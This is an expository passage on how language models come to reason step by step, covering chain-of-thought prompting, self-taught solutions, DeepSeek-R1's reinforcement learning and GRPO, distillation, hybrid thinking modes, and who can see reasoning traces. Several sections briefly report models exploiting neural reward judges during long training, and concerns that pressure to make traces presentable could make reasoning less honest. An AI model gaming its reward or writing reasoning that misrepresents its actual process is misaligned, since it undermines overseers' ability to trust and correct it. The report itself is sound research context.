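The sentence also raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%. PaLM was a base model, so the effect does not require instruction tuning, although this GPT-3 might have learned to respond to the sentence when OpenAI fine-tuned it on instructions. When Kojima and colleagues sampled many of PaLM's solutions and took the most common answer, the score rose again to 70.1%. Voting approximates the sum over chains, and it helps because several different solutions can reach the correct answer, while wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

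### How much was already there

If the skill comes from pretraining, more mathematical text should strengthen it. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, tested this at Google by training a general language model further on technical material. The resulting model, Minerva, correctly answered nearly a third of more than 200 undergraduate-level problems in physics, chemistry, economics and other subjects. According to *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026), it also solved about 50% of the competition problems in MATH, compared with roughly 7% for earlier models. A year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ weights to reach 40% through size alone.

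Some of that gain came from the worked examples in Minerva's prompt and from sampling many solutions before choosing an answer. GPT-2 had also trained on solutions, but writing its own did not help it answer correctly. Minerva was far larger and had trained on far more mathematics, and writing out the steps improved its answers.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) looked at whether models would write out reasoning steps without being cued to. They gave each model only a question and "A:". They then started a separate reply from each of the ten most likely first tokens, instead of only the most likely one as is normal, and continued each reply in the usual way.

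One question concerns a man who buys 16 glasses at 5 dollars each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. When Google's PaLM-2 started its reply with the most likely first token, it answered 60 dollars. Several replies that started with other tokens also gave 60. But the reply from the tenth most likely token began "We can calculate the price of 16 glasses", worked through the discount, and correctly answered 64 dollars.

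Wang and Zhou picked out such replies automatically by measuring the model's confidence in its answer. For each token of the answer, they subtracted the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely one, then averaged the differences. The average was 0.994 for the worked reply about the glasses and 0.029 for the bare "$60.00". For the first 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the most confident replies contained steps. Choosing the most confident reply raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%. The version of PaLM-2 that Google had fine-tuned on instructions, including many worked examples, scored 67.8% without this selection method.

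The base model could already write worked answers to school problems, but it usually ranked them below a bare number, like the model in the 40% example, which could write steps but never started with one. Much of fine-tuning's effect seems to have come from making those openings the most likely. The method used on the base model needs ten attempts and a way to choose among them, so the two scores don't measure quite the same thing, but they are close enough that fine-tuning probably didn't teach the skill from nothing.

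The limits of these hidden steps are also consistent with the model having learned them from ordinary text. PaLM-2 could usually find a correct path when the solution took one or two steps, but began to struggle at three or more. In long calculations, it tended to work from left to right instead of following the order of operations. On artificial puzzles that few people write about, the model learned more from worked examples in the prompt, and mostly copied the method they showed.

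### From a prompt to a habit

Instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many kinds of request, made the prompts largely unnecessary. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), Chung and colleagues at Google trained the Flan models on more than 1,800 tasks, but only nine of the datasets included written reasoning. When they left those nine out, instruction tuning made the models worse at solving problems step by step, presumably because nearly every training reply was a short answer. Including them reversed the loss, and the models could then reason without examples in the prompt.

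The nine datasets covered mathematics, questions that combine several facts, and questions about whether one sentence follows from another. This range is probably part of why chatbots show their working on subjects far from arithmetic. A model has no separate part for mathematics, and what it learns about how to begin a reply to one question affects how it begins replies to similar ones.

Preference training probably also encouraged worked answers. People comparing two replies can more easily check one that gives reasons, and if they prefer it, training makes such replies more common everywhere. The evidence for this is indirect, since the companies behind the main chatbots publish few details of their fine-tuning data. But the resulting habit is strong, and Ariel and colleagues found that models often show their working even when told not to.

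The habit of writing worked answers was weaker in earlier chat models. Wang and Zhou found that Mistral-7B, a small model, sometimes gave answers without working through the steps even after instruction tuning. It scored 31.2% on GSM8K when it answered normally, and 38.2% when they tried other openings to its responses and looked for ones that led to worked steps.

### Solutions that models wrote themselves

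Paying people to write solutions is expensive, but a model that can already solve some problems can write its own. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, write solutions to problems with known answers. They kept the solutions that reached the correct answer, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the cycle. When the model failed, they showed it the correct answer and asked for steps that led there. On GSM8K, the resulting model answered 10.7% of problems correctly, against 5.8% for the same model trained on answers alone. On a test of common-sense questions, the method raised accuracy from 60.0% to 72.5%.

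Each cycle raises p(s | x) for chains that ended in the right answer, including chains that got there by luck. Wei and colleagues reproduce a lucky chain from LaMDA. A third of 36 penguins go for a swim and another third go in to eat, and the question is how many are still sunbathing. The model worked out that 12 penguins swim and 12 eat, then answered 12 without subtracting either group from 36. The answer is correct, so a filter that checks only the result would keep this solution as a good example.

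Cobbe and colleagues had accepted the same risk. They trained a second model, called a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct, and used it to choose among 100 sampled solutions to each problem. They labelled the verifier's training examples by final answer alone, and noted that this would mark some flawed solutions as correct. Verification still helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

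In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to judge every step of a solution. They collected about 800,000 of these judgments on solutions to MATH problems and trained a reward model to predict them. When this model picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, 78.2% of its choices were correct. A reward model trained on final answers reached 72.4%, and a majority vote reached 69.6%.

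Lightman and colleagues used the step labels to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solver. Developers can also use step rewards in reinforcement learning, but the quality of the labels matters a good deal. In *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving*, Jie, Luong and colleagues (2023) saw no clear advantage for step rewards in preliminary tests, and blamed their use of automatic labels instead of human ones. When developers trained models to write separate reasoning traces, they mostly went back to checking only the final result.

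### The style of the training solutions

A model imitates the style of the solutions it is trained on. Jie and colleagues prepared solutions to the same questions in several forms, some in prose and others as short programs, and fine-tuned the same base model on each. The model with 6.7 billion weights scored 41.0% on GSM8K after training on prose and 57.1% after training on Python programs.

Much of this gap probably comes from arithmetic. The researchers ran the programs to get the answers, so the model trained on Python only had to set up the calculation, while the prose model also had to carry it out. But wording mattered too. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, programs with descriptive variable names, such as "total_age", scored 69.3%, against 59.1% for programs with variables named "v1" and "v2".

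Style also matters in prompts. Two of Wei's colleagues rewrote the eight worked answers in their own words, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% with their versions, against 14.3% with the originals. A deliberately terse version scored 11.1%, still well above the 6.5% for answers without working. The choice of method can matter more than the wording. Two of the researchers failed to write examples that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote some that worked perfectly.

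Solutions also differ in how much they leave out. A textbook may go from one equation to the next in a single line where a beginner would need three. In *MathFimer*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to fill such gaps by removing one step from each existing solution and having the model restore it from the text on either side. They then ran the model between every pair of consecutive steps in other training sets and discarded any suggestion that nearly repeated the next line.

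Training on the expanded solutions raised the GSM8K score of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, from 67.8% to 75.2%. The score reached 83.3% after three rounds of expansion. Scores on harder problems rose less, and a few fell slightly. One model that already specialized in mathematics dropped from 59.8% to 58.9% on MATH.

The model that wrote the extra steps was a mathematics specialist, so it may also have passed on some of its skill. To check this, Yan and colleagues had a specialist model of the same kind completely rewrite the original solutions. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on text written by another. The rewritten solutions alone raised the score from 67.8% to 83.3%, as much as three rounds of expansion had. Adding steps to them raised it to 86.2%. Finer steps therefore seem to help, but who wrote the solutions can matter more.

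### Worked solutions move into pretraining

In 2022, most of the worked solutions in a base model's training text were there because people had posted them online. Developers now add them deliberately, both in pretraining and in mid-training, a later stage that still uses next-token prediction but on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of text.

Hendrycks and colleagues had tried a version of this in 2021. Before fine-tuning their models on MATH, they trained them on more than 100,000 Khan Academy exercises with solutions and about 5 million computer-generated problems, some with step-by-step solutions. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights then scored 5.4% on MATH, slightly more than a GPT-3 model 130 times its size without this training.

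Recent work does this on a much larger scale, often with solutions that other models wrote. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), Akter and colleagues at Nvidia compared models pretrained with and without reasoning data, then fine-tuned both on more solutions. The models pretrained with reasoning data finished with an average gain of 19%, and more fine-tuning did not let the others catch up. Pretraining benefited most from varied reasoning data, while fine-tuning depended more on the quality of the examples. How much skill fine-tuning can bring out therefore depends on the data the developer used in pretraining. This goes against a simple reading of Wang and Zhou, in which pretraining on ordinary text supplies the skill and fine-tuning only brings it out.

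The added reasoning need not be about mathematics. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025), researchers at Microsoft had a model write explanatory reasoning for ordinary documents and added it to the training text. They found that pretraining then needed only about a third as much data to reach the same performance.

These practices also make newer base models harder to interpret. PaLM probably responded to "Let's think step by step" because it had been trained on many human solutions. A base model from 2026 that does the same may have been trained on millions of solutions by other models, including long reasoning traces with false starts and corrections. If it writes "Wait" halfway through a sum before any reinforcement learning, it may just be imitating those traces.

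Mid-training also affects how well the later stages work. *OctoThinker* (2025) examines why reinforcement learning had improved Alibaba's Qwen models much more than Meta's Llama models. Mid-training Llama on good mathematical text and long worked examples narrowed the gap. But the long examples also made the model's replies wordier and its reinforcement learning less stable.

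## How are models trained to reason in a separate trace before answering?

A model trained on worked solutions learns to produce steps like the ones in its training text. OpenAI's o1, launched in September 2024, instead learned largely from its own attempts and wrote a long reasoning trace before each answer. According to the launch post, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale reinforcement learning taught o1 to catch its own mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones and drop an approach that wasn't working. Its accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) kept rising as OpenAI put more computation into training and as the finished model reasoned for longer. Both of the post's charts show computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the computation.

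The post doesn't specify the algorithm, the training problems or the exact rewards. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow, and describes the governing rule as rewarding the outcome of the reasoning without supervising the reasoning itself. OpenAI hid o1's traces from users partly to protect that rule, and secondarily to stop other companies from training models on the traces.

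In January 2025, four months after o1, DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1*. *Nature* published a version of the paper later that year. R1 remains the best documented case of this kind of training.

### R1-Zero: rewards without examples

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspected that training on human solutions would limit the model, since people tend to leave out their checks and second thoughts when they write up a solution.

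DeepSeek wrote a short template for the base model to continue. It describes a conversation in which an assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the user the answer. It specifies that the reasoning goes between "think" tags and the answer between "answer" tags. The template ends with the question and an opening for the assistant's reply, and contains no advice on how to reason.

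A program gave the two rewards, one for a correct result and one for using the tags. For mathematics, it compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming, it ran the code on test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program couldn't easily tell whether they were correct. It also did not use another neural network as the judge, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

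At every training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Its AIME accuracy rose to 77.9% over 10,400 steps, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from 16 attempts. Its replies grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its traces.

The training setup contributed to the growth in length, although DeepSeek presents it as something the model developed by itself. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both length and accuracy jumped. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found a similar dependence across 20 released models trained this way. Models with a tight length limit learned to fit their reasoning inside it, because an unfinished attempt earns no reward, while those with a generous limit learned to write more.

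### One group of eight attempts

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question. Each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the pens problem and two end in the correct answer, 24 dollars. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Dividing by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does, gives a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. If all eight attempts use the tags properly, the format reward raises every score and the mean by the same amount, so the advantages don't change.

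A single success among eight would get +2.65, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. But if all eight attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions with nearly uniform results. Some researchers therefore leave the division out, though the model then learns less from hard questions with only a few correct attempts.

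Training then adjusts the weights to increase

J = average over i of [min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D].

Here ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it, so it starts at 1. Increasing J makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The clip function limits how much a single batch can change these probabilities. If ε = 0.2, making a correct attempt more than 20% more probable doesn't increase J any further. D measures how much the model differs from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for that difference. For R1, DeepSeek kept both limits loose, with ε at 10 and β at 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

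The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partial reply. This prediction is also hard for a long trace, because the model may later discard what it has written so far. GRPO does without the second network and instead compares each reply's reward with those of the other replies in its group.

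### What the reward leaves open

The reward doesn't check the steps, and in the basic form of GRPO every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. The trace that first multiplies 18 by 4, notices the mistake and goes on to reach 24 therefore becomes more probable as a whole, including the false start. A trace that reaches 24 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same credit.

Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions has a target for every token, so the model learns someone else's method, layout and tone. GRPO instead gives one score to a whole attempt, and a correct answer is rewarded whatever text comes before it. Suppose again that a model begins the pens problem by dividing in 60% of its attempts and by multiplying in 30%. GRPO moves probability from multiplying to dividing, although no one has marked either as the right method. STaR, an earlier procedure in which a model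 fine-tuned itself on its own successful solutions, could do something similar, but only GRPO also makes failures less probable.

Details of the formula can also shape the traces. In the version that *Klear-Reasoner* describes, the algorithm averages each attempt over its tokens, so a wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth as much penalty per token as one of 1,000. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that this encourages models to write more when they are wrong, so some of the growth in length may come from this averaging and not from better reasoning.

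### Repairing R1-Zero

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages, each aimed at some of these faults. The table gives scores for R1-Zero and the model after each stage. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, Aider is a programming test, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to those of a reference model.

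| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval | Aider | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 12.2 | 24.7 |
| After starter examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 6.7 | 50.1 |
| After first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| After filtered fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 44.8 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 53.3 | 87.6 |

The first stage gave the model a readable style. DeepSeek sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those that were legible and reached the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational tone, another model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of these examples. R1-Zero had usually written "we" or avoided pronouns, whereas R1 often writes "I". DeepSeek chose this because users find it more engaging, but warns that it may also lead them to trust the model more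 than they should. DeepSeek says the vivid first-person style mostly reflects its own engineering. The fine-tuned model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples.

The second stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, recovered most of that loss. It also included the reward for keeping to one language, which DeepSeek calculated as the share of words in the trace that are in the target language.

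For the third stage, DeepSeek used the improved model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping only correct ones and discarding traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 200,000 more examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and other everyday tasks. Fine-tuning on this collection broadened the model's abilities, and its score on Aider rose by 19 points.

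The last stage was a second round of reinforcement learning, which mixed checkable problems with ordinary requests. For the ordinary requests, DeepSeek did use neural networks to judge helpfulness and harmlessness. It used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them with longer training. The AlpacaEval score rose by about 25 points in this stage, while the mathematics score barely changed.

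So the finished model's trace was shaped by more than a reward for correct answers. People and other models rewrote the examples that set its style, and filters removed traces that users would have found hard to follow.

### Distilling traces into smaller models

Once one model can write good traces, other models can learn by copying them. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller Qwen and Llama models on the examples it had collected for R1, without any reinforcement learning. The method and loss are the same as in imitating worked solutions, but a model wrote the text, and most of it consists of traces. The small models learn to reproduce the false starts and the habit of writing "wait" as well as the mathematics.

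DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model could have learned this without distillation. It trained a Qwen base model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and the model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model reached 72.6% when trained by distillation. A weaker model finds fewer correct solutions to be rewarded for, whereas distillation trains it on solutions that a stronger model has already found.

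In a variant called on-policy distillation, the small model writes its own attempt, and the large model supplies its probabilities for each next token, which the small model learns to match. This corrects the small model's own mistakes, with feedback at every token rather than a single score at the end. The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using both kinds of distillation for its smaller models, in about a tenth of the computing time that the full sequence of training stages would have taken.

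### Does this training create reasoning or bring it out?

DeepSeek described R1-Zero's habits of checking and reconsidering as emerging from reinforcement learning. Many researchers suspected that the base model, V3-Base, already had them. DeepSeek itself gave some reason to think so when it reported that V3-Base had seen a large amount of reasoning text in pretraining, and that some of the web pages it learned from contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

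In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two small base models, one Qwen and one Llama, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more than Llama. Before training, Qwen already checked its work and backed out of dead ends, which Llama seldom did. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, it improved much as Qwen had. This worked even when the examples reached wrong answers, so Llama had needed the habits rather than correct solutions.

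Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the question measurable by using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A base model that solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts will nearly always fail in a single try, but its chance of at least one success in 256 tries is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or more than 99%. If reinforcement learning only makes such successes more frequent, the trained model should lead at k = 1 and the base model should catch up as k grows.

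Across mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k. On one set of science problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at k = 128. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read one base model's correct replies to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, a distilled model beat its base model at every k they tested, which suggests that it had learned something new from its teacher.

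Another approach is to try to rebuild the trained model from the base model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences of reasoning traces into 5 to 15 kinds by patterns in the network's internal activity. For each kind, they found a vector that made the base model produce that kind of reasoning when added to its activity. They then had the base model write, and wherever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, they identified the kind of reasoning the trained model was using and added the matching vector.

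For models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered on average about 76% of the gap between the base and trained models, although the vectors were applied to only about 5% to 12% of tokens. In the largest pair of models, accuracy on the school problems in GSM8K was 69.5% for the base model, 95.5% with the vectors and 97.2% for the trained model. When the kind of reasoning was chosen at random, recovery fell to 20% to 28%. For distilled models, the full method recovered only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may be worse at capturing what distillation changes.

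Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, got a similar result using words instead of vectors. They let a small base model write and substituted the trained model's token only where the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement on 120 AIME problems. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same, with no other change, recovered 35%. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules did not recover the rest, so the trained model's advantage comes from which tokens it chooses at particular points, not just from a reflective tone.

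Neither experiment shows a base model reasoning at the higher level unaided, though, because both use the trained model at every step. Replies in Zhang and colleagues' experiment averaged about 6,200 tokens, so replacing 4% of them means changing about 250 tokens per reply. Most of the skill may be knowing which tokens to change and what to change them to. Using the base model's own top choice at the same positions gave 14.7% accuracy, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's tokens.

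### The replies of 2026

Several later studies support Yue and colleagues. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Yang studied models that already wrote reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, a case that Yue and colleagues had left open. Yang split each gain into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part never added more than 2.1 points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the solutions.

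Other researchers found that the total number of problems a model can solve may hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed only the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Some of the gains may be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Chance is less likely to explain a second experiment, in which training only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts raised its pass@256 on difficult tests above the base model's.

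Longer training also seems to matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve each within 64 attempts. Yet in another run, 2,000 further steps past an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the scoring ignored formatting. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), training changes a network only slightly at first, and long training on unfamiliar tasks pushes it past that phase. This would explain why ProRL researchers in 2025 saw new abilities after prolonged training.

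Reinforcement learning may teach models more on tasks that use tools. *KARL* (2026) describes a model trained this way to act as a research agent. Its best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in sixteen. However, the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, so sixteen is a small number for this comparison.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as being able to solve a problem. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines the boundary as everything a model would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. But a language model gives every token some probability, so unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, the model would eventually write any solution of finite length, as would a program that picked tokens at random. Training could not expand the boundary under that definition.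 Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on their base models having succeeded within a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

With a realistic number of attempts, the evidence suggests that ordinary training runs in mathematics bring out abilities the model already has rather than create new ones. Training can't reinforce successes the model never has, and GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every attempt fails. But this limit can change, because each round of training affects which solutions the next round is likely to find. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes using this effect by choosing the order of the training problems. The experiments also used fairly small open models, mostly with 32 billion weights or fewer, and short runs by the standards of the leading developers, so they provide little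 evidence about what the much larger runs behind the strongest models of late 2026 have added.

The difference may not matter much to someone using the model. Raising the chance of a correct proof from one in a thousand to one in two is a large practical gain, even if the base model could occasionally have produced the same proof.

### Models that can answer either way

R1 wrote a trace for almost every prompt, which wastes time when the prompt is only a greeting. In DeepSeek's fine-tuning data, however, the reply to "hello" had no chain of thought. Developers soon extended this idea by building hybrid models, which can answer with or without a trace.

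The Qwen team's 2025 report describes how it trained a model that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. The first two stages resemble R1's, with starter examples followed by reinforcement learning. A third stage, which the team calls thinking mode fusion, is supervised fine-tuning on a mix of replies with traces, which the model wrote at the previous stage, and replies that go straight to the answer. A short flag in the user's message sets which kind the model should produce. Replies without reasoning still contain the trace's opening and closing tags, with nothing between them. This keeps the format the same in both modes and lets an application suppress the trace by supplying the empty pair itself.

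A final stage of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, including following the flag. The model's score on the team's test of switching modes correctly rose from 88.7% to 98.9%. Combining the modes had a drawback, since the model's scores on the hardest mathematics and programming problems fell slightly during the last two stages. The team accepted this in return for a more versatile model, but in July 2025 it began releasing separate models for the two modes. The next month, DeepSeek combined both modes in DeepSeek-V3.1.

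Fusion also enabled Qwen3 to answer from an unfinished trace, which the team had not trained it to do directly. If a trace reaches a limit set by the user, the software inserts a statement that time is short, closes the reasoning channel and lets the model answer. Because the model has learned to answer after both full and empty traces, it also does reasonably well after a partial one. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) similarly shortened traces by closing the channel, and also lengthened them by replacing the model's attempt to stop with "Wait".

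These thinking budgets interrupt the model from outside. Developers can also train it to plan for a given length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in each prompt and used a reward of the form

r = c − α |n* − n|,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n* is the requested number of tokens and n is the number written. If α is 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3, so a correct answer of the wrong length still earns more than a wrong answer of the right length. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to respond to a coarser setting, with low, medium and high levels of reasoning effort that a developer names in the prompt.

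The next step was to let the model decide whether to reason before answering. *AdaptThink* (2025), by researchers at Tsinghua University, rewards a model for skipping the trace as long as its accuracy doesn't suffer. This shortened the replies of a small distilled version of R1 by an average of 53% on three sets of mathematics problems and slightly raised its accuracy. In February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic began to replace fixed budgets with "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides whether to reason, and for how long, based on each request. Developers can use an effort setting to make it more or less likely to reason. Anthropic hasn't published how it trained this behaviour.

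The reasoning trace has become less separate from the rest of what a model writes. Pachocki reports that modern models mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to reward only the outcome and leave the reasoning unsupervised.

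## What happens to the reasoning trace in use, and can people follow it?

Most people who use a reasoning model never see its full reasoning trace, because most commercial products show only a summary or nothing. Software separates the trace from the answer and usually discards it before the next question. Researchers who can get full traces find them long, repetitive, and occasionally senseless. Readers also seem poor at judging which parts of a trace influenced what came next.

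### From prompt to answer

Suppose someone asks an app built on gpt-oss for the price of 18 pens. The model can only continue text, so the app uses a template to write out the whole conversation as one string. Each message begins with a special token and its author's role, such as "user" or "assistant", and ends with another special token. A system message at the top sets the reasoning effort and lists the channels the model may use: analysis, commentary and final. The string ends just after the start of a new assistant message, so the model has to begin by naming a channel.

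The model normally writes its reasoning trace in the analysis channel, then its answer in the final channel. OpenAI's parser can run while the model is writing, so an app can hide the trace and show the answer as it appears.

R1 and Qwen3 use a simpler format, with one pair of "think" tags around the trace and the answer after the closing tag. If the model never writes the closing tag, the parser has no answer to show. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. They hid single sentences in prompts of 120,000 tokens and asked R1 about them. R1 got 95 of 100 right, but in one reply it broke off mid-sentence, switched to a lesson in Chinese on a Java programming technique, and stopped without closing the trace.

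OpenAI's more elaborate format can fail too. In a forum post, *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer describes an app that worked well when a question needed a couple of tool calls. When it needed five or more, the software sometimes treated the model's raw tool call as the final answer and ended the task.

### What the model keeps

If the user then asks "And 30 pens?", the app builds a new string. OpenAI tells developers to include the first question and its final answer but leave out the trace, so the model no longer has any false starts it made on the first question. If the user asks how the model worked out the first price, it has to reconstruct a method from the question and the answer.

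Tool calls are the exception. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model notes in the analysis channel that it needs a weather function, writes the call in the commentary channel, and ends with a token that pauses generation. The app runs the function and adds the result, sunny and 20 degrees, as a new message. It then gives the model everything so far, including the trace, because the model is still partway through its reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) instructs developers to keep the trace through any number of calls and drop it once the model has given a final answer, though the calls themselves can stay.

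The commentary channel can also hold text for the user. For instance, the model may write a short plan there before creating several files. The app is supposed to display this plan, which is separate from both the trace and the final answer.

Claude also needs its earlier reasoning after a tool call, but Anthropic doesn't let developers read it. Each thinking block comes with a signature, which Anthropic describes as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Developers have to return these blocks only when they use tools. They send the signature back unchanged, and Anthropic's servers can decrypt it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also sells access to Claude. According to its guide *Thinking encryption*, the signature lets the system check that Claude wrote the block.

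### Who can see the trace

DeepSeek and Qwen publish the weights of reasoning models, and the weights of gpt-oss are also public, so anyone who runs these models can read everything they write.

Access to the reasoning traces of the leading closed models has narrowed. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, but the Claude 4 models return a summary. A different model writes that summary, which is never passed to Claude, according to Anthropic's *使用擴展思考進行構建*, a Chinese edition of its developer guide. Developers get the summary by default with Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier Claude 4 models. With Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, they get an empty block unless they request the summary, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. Anthropic invites customers who need full traces in "rare cases" to contact its sales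 team.

OpenAI shows summaries of its hosted models' reasoning in ChatGPT and to developers. The model that writes them also blocks harmful content. Google once let users read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 (Marjanović and colleagues, 2025). *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) left out Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 because developers could get only summaries of their traces.

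The companies give several reasons for hiding traces. OpenAI wants to keep competitors from training on them, and warns that a trace may contain harmful material or repeat instructions that an app's developer meant to keep private. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, adds that if users could read the traces, developers would feel pressure to make them look good, and training a model to write presentable reasoning could make the reasoning less honest. The Forum therefore declines to recommend publishing them.

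DeepSeek's experience gives this argument some support, because it published R1's traces and also shaped their style to suit readers. But if a company keeps its traces secret, outsiders can't check whether it has shaped them too.

More practically, users complain that they can't read the model's reasoning in their own session logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, saves a log of each session on the user's computer. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening these logs to see how the model had reasoned and finding a 600-character signature instead of text. Only Anthropic has the key to decrypt it. Someone investigating why the tool deleted a file, for example, could see what it did but not the reasoning it wrote beforehand.

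Outside researchers therefore work mostly on a few open-weight models, mainly R1, the Qwen family and gpt-oss. They can't assume that closed models reason in the same style. Even the open models differ. Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3's traces resemble R1's, while those of gpt-oss are much shorter and lack the repeated checks. Summaries are a poor substitute for full traces when studying style, because the model that writes them can turn a rambling or garbled trace into tidy prose.

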